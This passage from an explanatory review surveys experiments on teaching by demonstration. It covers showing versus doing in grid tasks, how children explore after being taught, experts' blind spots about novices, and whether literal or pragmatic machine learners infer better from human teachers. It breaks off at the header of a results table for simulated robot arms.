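Extra wandering could also be carelessness, so a later paper by Ho and colleagues, *Communication in Action*, fitted two models to each person's routes. One model planned only for points, with an adjustable amount of randomness, and the other also planned for what an observer would come to believe. Adding the observer's beliefs didn't significantly improve the fit for the doing group (p = 0.15), but it improved the fit for the showing group by far more than chance could explain (p < 10⁻³⁹), which suggests that randomness alone could not account for the loops.

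### Taking a risk to make a point

*Communication in Action* also includes a new experiment in which people could lose many points by showing the task. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for a red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person two squares instead of one, which could take them over a red tile. The jumpers worked three times in four on rounds when they were strong and one time in four on rounds when they were weak.

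Suppose a person can either jump over a red tile or lose 5 points by taking a detour of five extra steps. A failed jump lands on the red tile, so a person who jumps loses an average of 2.5 points if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. Someone who jumps must therefore think the jumpers are strong, and an observer can infer this even if the jump fails.

Of the 80 participants, 39 just played the game (the doing group). The other 41 (the showing group) played knowing that a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They gained 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if the partner was wrong. Compared with the doing group, the showing group jumped about 0.7 more times per round, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high.

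Repeated safe jumps would be enough to teach an observer who only counts how often jumps succeed. A risky jump makes sense as a signal if the demonstrator expects the observer to consider why anyone would take the risk. Ho and colleagues therefore regard the risky jumps as strong evidence that people plan around an observer's understanding of their intentions.

The incentive to teach was large, however. Changing the partner's answer from wrong to right was worth 100 points, while a red tile took away only 10. The teaching model fitted the doing group's routes slightly but significantly better than the purely task-directed model did. This could mean that some people behave a little informatively without being told to teach, or that the task-directed model leaves out something else about how people play.

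### What observers gained

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues gave the 464 routes from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants. Each person watched one route and judged which colours were safe. Some also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the answer. The researchers attached this message to routes from both groups, so it was sometimes false. The design called for two observers for each route under each set of instructions, or 1,856 people in total.

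A route from the showing group multiplied an observer's odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and the message multiplied them by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time with a route from the showing group, 73% with the message alone, and 80% with both.

The teacher's effort therefore mattered more than the observer's interpretation. This suggests that people collecting demonstrations gain more by asking demonstrators to teach than by telling the learner that the demonstrators are teaching. Telling observers this raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as a better route did (3.3 points), but improved their accuracy much less.

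The comparison may understate the value of interpretation. Observers who didn't get the message weren't told the demonstrator's intentions, but they could still guess that someone looping back and forth over a purple tile was trying to communicate something. In *Communication in Action*, a model observer that started out uncertain whether people were teaching assigned teaching a higher probability for the showing group's routes. Human observers could presumably make the same inference, in which case some of them already suspected what was in the message.

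Milli and Dragan's ranking implies that a false message should not help, and may hurt, if observers would otherwise have interpreted the route correctly. Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the route and the message, meaning they did not detect a different effect when the message was false. However, their estimate is imprecise and is compatible with either a small benefit or a slight loss for people who watched the doing group.

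The teacher's effort had an even larger advantage in the jumper experiment. The researchers assigned 320 observers to the 80 demonstrators, again with and without the message. Routes from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. The paper reports a factor of 2.31, though its coefficient of 0.90 corresponds to 2.46. The message had no effect on accuracy (p = 0.90) or confidence. Ho and colleagues point out that observers only had to choose between strong and weak jumpers, rather than among eight combinations of colours, so interpretation had less to add.

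### When children treat an action as a lesson

Beliefs about the demonstrator can matter more to children. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Butler and Markman in which a wooden block called a "blicket" landed on some paperclips while an adult was tidying up, and the paperclips stuck to it. Some children saw the adult drop the block and say "Oops!" Others saw the adult place it there deliberately, either without addressing them or after saying "Look, watch this." The children then received blocks that weren't magnetic.

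Four-year-olds who heard "Look, watch this" explored the blocks more and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. Those who saw a deliberate placement did no more of this than those who saw an accident. All the children saw the same physical effect, so the adult's communication made them expect other blickets to be magnetic. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, examined what children conclude from the things a teacher leaves out. They built a coloured-pipe toy with four hidden functions. Pulling one tube made a squeak, a button switched on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes contained mirrors that reversed the child's face. They tested 85 four- and five-year-olds in a science museum.

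An adult demonstrated the toy's squeak to three groups. In the teaching group, she said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", pulled the tube twice, and let the child play. In the interrupted group, she gave the same lesson but then said she had to stop and write something down. In the naive group, she said she had just found the toy and seemed to discover the squeak by accident. The remaining children saw no function demonstrated.

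| What the child saw | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.3 |
| Apparent accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | not measured | 1.15 |

The taught children explored least on every measure. They also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference. Play time is the weakest measure, because the children who saw the apparent accident played only 14 seconds longer than the taught children.

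Children in the interrupted group heard the same words and saw the same actions, but they had reason to think the teacher might have shown them more without the interruption. The lack of further demonstration therefore no longer suggested that the toy did nothing else.

A second experiment, with 64 children, separated teaching from skilled action. The adult taught some children directly, while others overheard her teaching another child or their own parent. The last group watched her say to herself "I like to make my toy squeak" and pull the tube twice. She acted like Tim, who knew his toy well and only wanted the squeak.

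Of the other three functions, children found an average of 0.50 after receiving the lesson directly, 0.75 after overhearing it being given to another child, 1.00 after the adult had played for her own pleasure, and 1.31 after a lesson to a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children expected a lesson for another child to suit their own knowledge, but didn't expect this of a lesson for an adult. They acknowledge that the children may also have paid less attention to their parents than to an unfamiliar child.

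### The cost of trusting what a teacher leaves out

The children in the teaching group reasoned sensibly, but from a false assumption about the teacher. A teacher who knew the toy, wanted to help and had enough time would have shown all four functions, leaving little to discover. The experimenter knew about the other functions but deliberately didn't mention them. A teacher who didn't know about them could have misled the children just as easily.

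Children can guard against a teacher's ignorance when it is obvious, as with the adult who had just found the toy. None of these experiments included a teacher who was both ignorant and confident, like the cook who holds up a second chopping board on a guess. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before the lesson when the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored. Even a teacher who knows everything currently known about a subject can discourage a learner from finding something new.

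The same reasoning can make children copy steps that aren't needed. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) describes someone who wipes their hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. After one demonstration, a child might think wiping helps to open the jar, but after several, the child may notice that the person always turns the lid and only sometimes wipes their hands.

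Their first experiment tested whether children use this kind of evidence. An adult told 81 children, with an average age of four and a half, that she didn't know how to make a toy play music. She then tried five sequences of three actions. In one condition, the music played whenever the last two actions were a pull and then a shake, regardless of the first action. It didn't play when a sequence ended in a shake without a pull just before it. A child who tracked the results could infer that the first action was unnecessary. In another condition, only one full sequence worked, so children had good reason to copy all three actions.

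Children were more likely to copy sequences that had produced the music. Some used a shorter sequence that they had never seen anyone perform on its own, so they were not simply replaying what they had watched.

A second experiment compared a knowledgeable teacher with a naive demonstrator who performed the same actions with the same results. Children copied the whole sequence more often when it came from the teacher. Buchsbaum and colleagues explain that this can be reasonable, because someone who knows how a toy works has less reason to include a useless step. Copying the whole sequence is a mistake, though, when the teacher includes a useless step out of habit.

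A teacher's wording can strengthen children's tendency to copy inefficient actions. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes work by Clegg and Legare, who found that children copied such actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The first phrase presents the action as a convention, and the second as one person's way of getting something done.

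### Natural pedagogy and its critics

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely offer a different explanation of why children learn so readily from teachers. In their theory of natural pedagogy, they propose that human communication is specialized for passing on cultural knowledge. Eye contact, pointing and the tone adults use with babies are ostensive signals, which mark what follows as intended for the learner. In their view, even infants respond to these signals by expecting relevant information that applies beyond the present case.

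Some evidence comes from a well-known mistake that ten-month-old babies make. After watching an adult repeatedly hide a toy under container A and then hide it under container B, they tend to keep reaching for A. As Shafto and colleagues report, Topál and colleagues found that babies made this mistake significantly less often when the adult didn't call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. According to natural pedagogy, babies make the mistake because they have drawn too general a lesson, that toys belong in container A.

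Shafto and colleagues regard natural pedagogy as compatible with their model, and a learner could use both. In Bayesian terms, natural pedagogy describes a prior, the expectation that a teacher's message will be general, while their model describes a likelihood, which depends on how a teacher selects examples.

The squeaking toy experiment makes it harder to claim that direct signals alone explain how children respond to a demonstration. Children still explored after an interrupted lesson that included the signals, and they explored less after overhearing a lesson addressed to another child. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct signals are neither sufficient nor necessary for preschoolers to treat a demonstration as teaching. They don't consider this a refutation of natural pedagogy, since that theory concerns infants, and preschoolers may have learned that lessons can also come without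 direct signals. The signals addressed to the other child may have helped too.

In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated part of the toy experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy that also had four functions. They added a condition in which the child found a function alone, and the adult then took the toy away and said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" In a matching condition, the adult only said "Super."

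| What happened before free play | Share of play spent on the known function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated, as a lesson | 52% | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| Adult demonstrated, then interrupted herself | 29% | 6.2 | 1.34 |
| Child discovered, adult endorsed it as the way to play | 53% | 5.8 | 1.09 |
| Child discovered, adult only said "Super" | 43% | 6.1 | 1.03 |

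The lesson again led children to try fewer kinds of action. They also found fewer functions, but that difference missed the threshold Zsoldos and Király had set to allow for testing two hypotheses. The taught children scored significantly lower on both measures than children who received no intervention. Play time didn't differ between the groups. The result is a partial replication. Zsoldos and Király also cite a direct replication by Shneidman and colleagues among the studies that found less exploration after teaching.

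When children had found the function themselves, the adult's endorsement led them to spend about half their time on it but did not clearly reduce their exploration. This suggests that a teacher can mark something as important without implying that there is nothing else to find. A demonstrator chooses what to show and could have shown more, whereas a child who finds a function by accident knows that nobody chose it.

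The evidence for this distinction is inconclusive. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups by what the adult said, children who had heard the teaching phrases tried fewer kinds of action overall (5.1 against 6.1). The researchers also replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function alone, so the discovery groups may have contained children who were more inclined to explore.

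Most of these studies took place in museums, laboratories and kindergartens. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes video recordings of hunter-gatherer children as young as two using natural pedagogy with infants, so the behaviour isn't confined to societies with formal schools. Hunter-gatherers teach less after infancy, when flexibility and independence become valuable, and the paper suggests this may be partly because teaching reduces exploration.

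### Showing compared with telling

Teachers can often explain a task in words instead of demonstrating it. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared the two methods in an online game in which a learner collected coloured shapes worth plus or minus one point. The teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers sent a written message, while others replayed the round while the learner watched. The first experiment included 227 pairs, of which 208 finished all ten rounds.

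The rule for which objects were valuable could be as simple as "blue is good" or could combine colour, shape and filling. At the end, learners gave the value of each of the eight possible objects. The paper's coefficients imply that learners who received messages had about 1.2 times the odds of a correct answer as learners who watched demonstrations when the rule was simplest, and about 3.6 times the odds when it was most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

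In a second experiment with 298 pairs, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers, who could see only which objects were valuable. Messages became much less effective, because these teachers could write "the top two on the left are bad" but couldn't state the rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. A person who knows which objects to collect can therefore demonstrate something useful without being able to name the features that matter to the learner.

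In 75% of the demonstrations in this second experiment, teachers who wanted to inform their partners collected the highest possible score, just as someone who was only playing well would. This doesn't contradict the grid experiments, because teachers here had little to gain from a detour. A high-scoring replay already showed the learner several valuable objects, and teachers had only a few seconds to move. But an observer can't count on loops or exaggerations to reveal whether somebody is teaching.

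### What small tasks leave open

The adult demonstrators in these experiments knew what they were supposed to teach, because they saw the rectangle or read which colours were safe before they chose what to show. The experiments therefore varied teaching intent while holding the relevant knowledge nearly constant, so their results can't establish how much teaching intent helps when the teacher is wrong. For example, a person who wrongly believed that a purple tile was safe would presumably loop over it in the same way.

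Observers in the grid experiments also knew they had to decide which of three colours were safe, or whether the jumpers were strong or weak. A beginner watching someone cook doesn't have a list of possible hazards, and may not realise that a second chopping board guards against one. The odds of 1.5 and 2.3 describe how well people choose among a few known alternatives, so we can't assume they apply to learning in a kitchen.

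Instructions created most of the contrast between doing and showing. Researchers told one group to earn points and paid the other for a partner's success. A parent tying a child's shoes before leaving the house wants both to get the shoes tied and to teach the child, and isn't paid for either. These experiments don't measure how often people teach without a prompt, and that frequency determines whether a pragmatic learner is worth building.

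Most of the adult teachers also couldn't find out whether learners had understood them. Shafto's students taught imaginary learners, and the teachers in Ho's grid experiments never saw their partners' answers. In the shape-collecting game, however, the teacher watched the learner play each new round before sending the next message or demonstration, and so could notice a misunderstanding and try to correct it.

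## Laboratory experiments on expert and novice teachers of people

In the experiments on showing, researchers gave the adult teachers the answer shortly before they taught it. Experts, by contrast, have often known a task for years and may not remember what confused them at first. Experiments with human learners suggest that experts teach some things better than beginners do and other things worse. They also suggest that teachers often misjudge the learner and choose examples that would suit the learner they imagine.

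### Experts and beginners as instructors

According to the training company OpenSesame, Pamela Hinds asked participants in a 1999 study to estimate how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn basic tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the participants were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds called this the curse of expertise.

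In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. As they learned the answers, they lost cues about how hard the questions were for novices. For example, someone who can't name a country's capital can guess that many other people can't either, but loses that cue after learning the name.

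A bad estimate of learning time doesn't prove bad teaching, since an expert could simply continue until the beginner had learned. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by Abstraction*, tested the teaching itself with an electronic circuit-wiring task. Experts gave novices more abstract and advanced statements than beginners did, and fewer concrete ones. An expert might explain that current needs a complete loop, for instance, while a beginner might say which wire to attach to which terminal. The effect on novices depended on the test:

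- On the task that the instructions covered, novices did better with a beginner as their instructor, and reported fewer problems with the instructions.
- On a different task in the same domain, novices did better with an expert.

Hinds and colleagues suggest that the experts' abstract concepts helped novices transfer what they had learned. Comparing expert and beginner instructors can't by itself establish that abstraction was the cause, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. But the comparison does show that a single test can be misleading about who teaches better.

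Skilled performers don't necessarily give better advice. *Tips From the Top* reports a series of studies with 8,693 participants, in which adults played a game after receiving advice from previous players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, although the best players gave more of it. *The Psychologist* notes that the studies didn't test whether people would benefit from the longer advice if they had more time to absorb it.

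### The expert blind spot

School algebra gives a more detailed example of what experts misjudge. *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) describes a problem in which a waiter called Ted multiplies his hourly wage by 6 hours, adds $66 in tips, and gets $81.90. The student has to find the wage. The same problem can appear as a word equation, which asks for an unknown number instead of a wage, or as the symbolic equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. Each format has an arithmetic version, in which the student only has to calculate (81.90 − 66) / 6.

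In one sample of 171 high school students, the success rates were:

| | Story | Word equation | Symbolic equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Students found the symbolic equations hardest, although all of them had studied algebra. On the story version, they often worked backwards. They could subtract the tips to get $15.90, then divide by 6 to get $2.65, without writing an equation. In an earlier sample of 76 students, working backwards and guessing and checking succeeded about 70% of the time on algebra problems, while manipulating symbols succeeded about half the time.

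Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, report how 105 teachers ranked these six types of problem by difficulty. High school teachers expected the algebra stories to be hardest, because they assumed students would first have to translate the words into an equation. Their ranking did not correlate with the students' results (τ = 0). Middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, expected the verbal problems to be easiest, and their ranking correlated with the results at τ = 0.733. For a ranking without ties, that means 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order.

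Nathan and colleagues argue that people with advanced knowledge have an "expert blind spot" and expect learners to find formal notation as convenient as they do. Practice also makes some of an expert's mental steps automatic, so experts are less able than novices to recall and describe them.

The two groups of teachers differed in the age of the students they taught as well as in their mathematical education. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* partly addresses this by studying 48 people still training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to regard equations as a prerequisite for story problems, whatever their programme or teaching plans. Both studies measured what teachers believed about students, not how much their students learned, so they don't show how much the blind spot harms teaching.

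### What subject knowledge contributes

Nathan and colleagues accept that subject knowledge is important for teaching and consider this well documented. They object to subject knowledge without knowledge of how novices learn, which is part of what Shulman called pedagogical content knowledge. Hinds and colleagues found better transfer with expert instructors, which is also evidence that expertise can help a learner.

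Nathan and colleagues also discuss a comparison by Grossman of six secondary school English teachers, all with strong knowledge of literature. Three had graduated from a teacher education programme. These three took 78% of their readings from books written for adolescents when they planned a course for a hypothetical class of ninth graders. The other three took 72% of theirs from the literary canon, and tended to use the detailed textual analysis they knew from university. This suggests that knowledge of students changes what a subject expert teaches. However, the sample is tiny, and a book that interests students more won't necessarily teach them more.

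The algebra comparison also provides little evidence about teachers who don't know the subject. A middle school teacher with less university mathematics can still work out Ted's wage. A teacher who can't solve the problem might sympathize with the students' confusion and still teach them a method that gives the wrong answer. The evidence for a blind spot therefore supports looking for teachers who understand beginners, but not choosing teachers who don't know the subject.

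### Good examples for the wrong learner

The Bayesian models of teaching assume that a teacher can predict what the learner will conclude from each set of examples. A real teacher has to estimate this and may overlook some of the hypotheses the learner is considering. A few examples can then seem conclusive to the teacher but leave the learner with several possibilities.

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures of a machine and five blocks, A to E. The machine switched on whenever blocks B and E were both on top, whatever else was there. The researchers told 20 online participants the rule and asked each for 3 to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. Ten new participants then learned from each teacher's examples and predicted the result for all 31 combinations of blocks.

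On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence in a learner's success as 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6% of the time, which Aboody and colleagues interpret as partial learning because it is well above 50%. That interpretation is doubtful because only 8 of the 31 combinations switch the machine on, so a learner who always answered "off" would be right 74% of the time.

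Of the learners' 200 explanations, 104 gave the correct rule and 42 named the wrong combination of blocks. Another 45 gave the wrong kind of rule, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together switch the machine on, but neither does alone. This is enough to identify the rule for a learner who considers only single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or". A learner who also considers three-block rules could still think the machine needs B and either E or C, and would have to see B and C fail together to rule that out. A learner with the spelling theory has no reason to abandon it, because "BE" is a word.

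Aboody and colleagues gave the teachers' examples to simulated learners that considered different sets of rules. A pragmatic learner, which treats the examples as teaching, became at least 95% sure of the right rule for 15 of the 20 teachers when it considered only the simplest rules. When it also considered rules that mixed "and" with "or", it reached that confidence for only five. A literal learner did so for 13 teachers with the simplest rules and for two when the mixed rules were included. Treating the examples as teaching therefore helped a little, but much less than having fewer rules to consider.

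In a second experiment, 200 new learners saw the same examples, but first learned how two other machines worked. Both depended on which blocks were on top, so learners had less reason to consider spacing or spelling. Average accuracy rose from about 85% to 92%, and 75% of learners gave the right rule. The number who gave the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7, while the number who named the wrong blocks barely changed, from 42 to 39.

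The teachers' examples were therefore adequate for many learners with suitable expectations, though five teachers' examples were inadequate even with the simplest set of rules. The teachers weren't asked what they thought learners might believe. They may have failed to imagine the other hypotheses, or imagined some of them and wrongly assumed no learner would take them seriously.

### Finding out what the learner believes

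Aboody's teachers had to choose all their examples without seeing any responses. Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, studied teachers who could learn about the learner while teaching. Across two online experiments with 312 adults, teachers chose examples to suit learners' background knowledge and adjusted them after feedback. Learners also gave more feedback when a teacher's examples didn't match what they already knew.

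A calculation with the block machine shows how one question can help. Suppose a teacher has shown the three examples above and is 80% sure that the learner considers only simple rules. The other possibility is that the learner is undecided between the true rule and "B and either E or C". The teacher asks what will happen with B and C. A learner who considers only simple rules will answer "off", while an undecided learner will answer "on" half the time. If the answer is "on", the teacher knows to demonstrate that B and C together leave the machine off. If it is "off", the teacher's confidence rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%, so another question may be worthwhile.

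Teachers don't always use such opportunities well. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored eighth graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours, with plenty of dialogue. The tutors still tended to overestimate how much their students knew and sometimes missed misconceptions. Feedback may be easier to use in a small task, where a wrong answer points to one of a few possible mistakes, than in a long tutoring conversation.

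Human teachers seem to know some things about learners that the standard models of teaching leave out. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) asked teachers to design bead necklaces from which a learner could work out certain short patterns. To teach the patterns 00, 100 and 101, people were more likely to choose 0010010100, while the standard model favoured 1000000101. The human-made necklaces were simpler overall, and people learned best from them. Adding a preference for simplicity to the model did not fully close the gap between its necklaces and the human-made ones. Teachers can therefore have useful expectations about learners even if they overlook some of the hypotheses that learners consider.

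### How learners judge their teachers

A learner can limit the damage from a poor teacher by trusting that teacher less. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, asked 1,024 adults to rate a cartoon character who taught someone about a gadget with four functions. Two functions were useful (telling the time and reporting the weather) and two were trivial (beeping and saying "hello"). The character discovered one, two or all four functions, then demonstrated some or all of what he had found.

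Their model estimates how much a teacher cares about informing the learner by comparing what he showed with what he knew. Suppose a careful teacher demonstrates each function he knows with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.3, and that both kinds are equally common. If a teacher shows the only function he knows, the probability that he is careful is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If he knows two and shows one, the learner receives the same demonstration, but the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42), or 30%.

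Participants gave higher ratings to teachers who showed more functions or more valuable ones, and lower ratings to those who had known more than they showed. They only partly excused teachers for leaving out functions they didn't know about. Among teachers who showed everything they knew, those who knew two functions still received higher ratings than those who knew one. Participants became more forgiving after answering questions about the teacher's knowledge and intentions. The average rating for a teacher who knew and showed a single function rose by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale.

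Children make similar judgements. Bass and colleagues cite experiments in which six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher as less helpful when the teacher showed only one of a toy's several functions than when the teacher showed the only function of another toy. Even four-year-olds preferred the fully informative teacher when they could choose between two. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) found that adults also judge teachers negatively for teaching by rote.

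The adults who rated the cartoon teachers already knew what the gadget could do. Real learners usually don't, which is why the children with the squeaking toy stopped exploring it. The players in *Tips From the Top* also lacked such information about their advisors. They believed the best performers' advice had helped them more, apparently because there was more of it. Learners may therefore be good at adjusting for omissions they notice, but a long and confident lesson can keep them from noticing.

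### What this predicts for a machine learner

None of these experiments involved teaching a machine, so applying them to one is an inference. People probably know even less about a machine's prior beliefs than about another person's. Suppose someone teaches a household robot to handle fragile mugs gently, and all the fragile mugs are on the top shelf. The robot might learn to be gentle with anything on that shelf. Even a teacher who is very skilled at handling mugs may never think to demonstrate with a plastic cup from that shelf, just as Aboody's teachers overlooked some of their learners' theories.

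Beginners may also have less of an advantage as teachers when the learner is a machine. Aboody and colleagues suggest that people might estimate a learner's hypotheses by recalling their own, which should favor someone who has only just learned, but no one can recall learning the way a robot does. What human students find difficult may also be a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine, since a program that solves equations might solve Ted's equation more easily than the story problem about his wages.

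Designers could try the remedies that worked with people. They could train the robot on related tasks first, so that it considers the kinds of rules its teachers have in mind, or let teachers see its predictions before they choose the next example. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* offers some support for showing teachers how a machine judges, since examples selected by a model of teaching helped people predict an AI system's judgements. People only slightly preferred these examples to random ones, though, so they might not find the most useful examples on their own.

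The form of teaching may matter too. Sumers and colleagues found that when teacher and learner perceive different things, as a person and a robot often do, the mismatch harms explanations more than demonstrations. But a robot can still learn the wrong rule from a demonstration. If the findings about human learners also apply to robots, letting teachers see the robot's predictions should improve their choice of examples more than extra practice at the task would.

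## Experiments in which people teach machines

Human observers judged the coloured tiles more accurately after watching someone who was showing the task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues also gave the routes from their tile experiment to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard literal learner that adjusts a weight for each tile colour to make the observed route as probable as possible. The learned weights were closer to the true ones when the routes came from the showing group, though Ho and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference.

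A short calculation shows why a literal learner can benefit from teaching. Suppose a person can step onto either a white or a purple tile on the way to the goal, and both routes are equally long. The learner initially considers it equally likely that purple tiles are safe or carry a 2-point penalty, and it assumes the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Under that rule, a person steps on purple half the time if it is safe and 12% of the time if it isn't. One purple step raises the learner's probability that purple is safe from 50% to 81%, and three such choices raise it to 99%. A white step lowers it from 50% to 36%. A person who is only crossing the grid chooses white half the time even when purple is safe, and so often pushes the learner towards the wrong answer.

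Two features of the experiment probably helped. Extra steps carried no penalty, so the routes people took when showing didn't look incompetent. Ho and colleagues also prevented the algorithm from giving any colour a positive weight. Otherwise, it might have inferred from the loops over purple tiles that the person liked purple. A designer can impose this restriction only if they already know that the colours are neutral or harmful.

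### A pragmatic learner with real teachers

A pragmatic learner should do even better with the showing group, because it models people as having a reason to loop over a purple tile. Milli and Dragan tested this on the same routes. Each learner started by assigning equal probability to the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, updated those probabilities after observing a route, and chose the most probable combination. The pragmatic learner used Ho and colleagues' model of showing as planning over an observer's beliefs, with the settings they had found to best match the human routes.

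The pragmatic learner was less accurate than the literal learner with the doing group, as Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. It was also slightly less accurate with the showing group, where the theorem predicts it should be more accurate. The second difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't establish that literal learning is better with people who are trying to teach. But they give a designer no reason to choose the pragmatic learner. If it is no more accurate with teachers and less accurate with everyone else, it isn't worth using, however many of the users are teachers.

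When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner came out ahead. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model.

Perhaps some people in the showing group weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan checked whether the doing model or the teaching model fitted each person better. The doing model fitted better for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70.0% of the showing group. They then simulated a showing group in which people followed the teaching model 70% of the time and the doing model otherwise. The pragmatic learner's accuracy dropped by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

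People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single route. Milli and Dragan modelled this as a mixture in which a person follows the teaching model with a fixed probability at each step. A probability of one half fitted the showing group best. When every simulated person used that mixture, the pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person instead had the probability that best fitted one real participant, its accuracy fell to 90% again, so differences between people matter more than the average amount of teaching.

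The mixture's good fit may mean only that each model gives too little probability to some steps people actually take. Even 99% teaching and 1% doing fitted the routes far better than pure teaching, which could happen if the pure model gives some of those steps almost no probability. Suppose the teaching model gives a step a probability of one in a million and the doing model gives it one half. Mixing in 1% of the doing model raises the probability to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times as high.

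Neither mixture explains the whole result. With 90% accuracy, the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one, but on the human routes it didn't. Milli and Dragan also tried using the mixture as the pragmatic learner's model of people, and it did no better, in line with their proof that better predictions don't guarantee better inferences. They conclude that people depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that these departures affect the literal learner less.

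Omissions are a plausible explanation, though Milli and Dragan didn't test this. Suppose all three colours are safe, and someone loops over orange and purple but skips cyan. A pragmatic learner models the person as a teacher who would show every safe colour, so it infers that cyan is dangerous. A literal learner treats the omission as only weak evidence of danger, because a person crossing the grid for points has no reason to visit every colour.

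These results come from one kind of grid and about 60 people. The people in the showing group also believed that another person would watch them, so they may have taught differently than they would teach a machine.

### When a model of the teacher helps

In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) found a clear advantage for a pragmatic learner. They asked 39 online workers to help a friend learn four rules about text by writing strings that followed or broke each rule. One rule allowed only strings of exactly five digits, and another required square brackets at both ends.

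The workers wrote between 1 and 13 strings for each rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Many of the strings that broke a rule were near misses. For the five-digit rule, for example, a worker might give 12345 as a correct string and then 1234 as an incorrect one, which shows that the number of digits matters. Similar strings tended to appear together, usually starting with a correct one.

Ouyang and Frank then gave these strings to a literal and a pragmatic learner, each of which chose between the true pattern and two similar ones. One set for the five-digit rule consisted of 01234, 00000 and 58432, all labelled correct. These strings also fit "any five characters" and "any number of digits". The literal learner assumes weak sampling, so when the strings fit all three patterns, it relies only on its initial preference for patterns with short descriptions. If description length is measured by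 the number of characters in a pattern's code, the literal learner gives the true rule a probability of 9%. The pragmatic learner also considers what else a teacher would have written. Someone teaching "any five characters" would probably have included a letter, and someone teaching "any number of digits" would probably have varied the length.

Across a range of settings, the pragmatic learner did at least about as well as the literal one and sometimes much better, with an accuracy of 0.8 compared with 0.25 in one case. The two were about equal when the pragmatic learner assumed a teacher with α = 1, so it benefited only from assuming a more selective teacher.

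Ouyang and Frank also gave their pragmatic learner a more realistic model of what a lesson looks like. There are far too many possible sets of strings to consider, so they limited the imagined teacher to sets that people had written for the true pattern or its two alternatives. Choosing among only three patterns also made the task easier. Human learners who saw the workers' strings came up with other rules, for example that the digits had to be in increasing order. Ouyang and Frank warn that wrong labels could be especially harmful to a learner built to assume that its teacher is helpful.

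In a simulation, researchers can design the teacher and learner to suit each other. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* does this with two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. One arm demonstrates an arrangement, and the other must infer the intended arrangement and produce it. If the red and green blocks start side by side, pushing the blue block up to the red one could mean "put blue next to red" or "put all three together".

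During training, the teaching arm received an extra reward whenever it could identify its own goal from its movements. It learned to move the red block to the blue one when only those two belonged together. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, 9% of its demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% for a naive arm that learned only to reach the goals.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
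|---|---|---|---|---|
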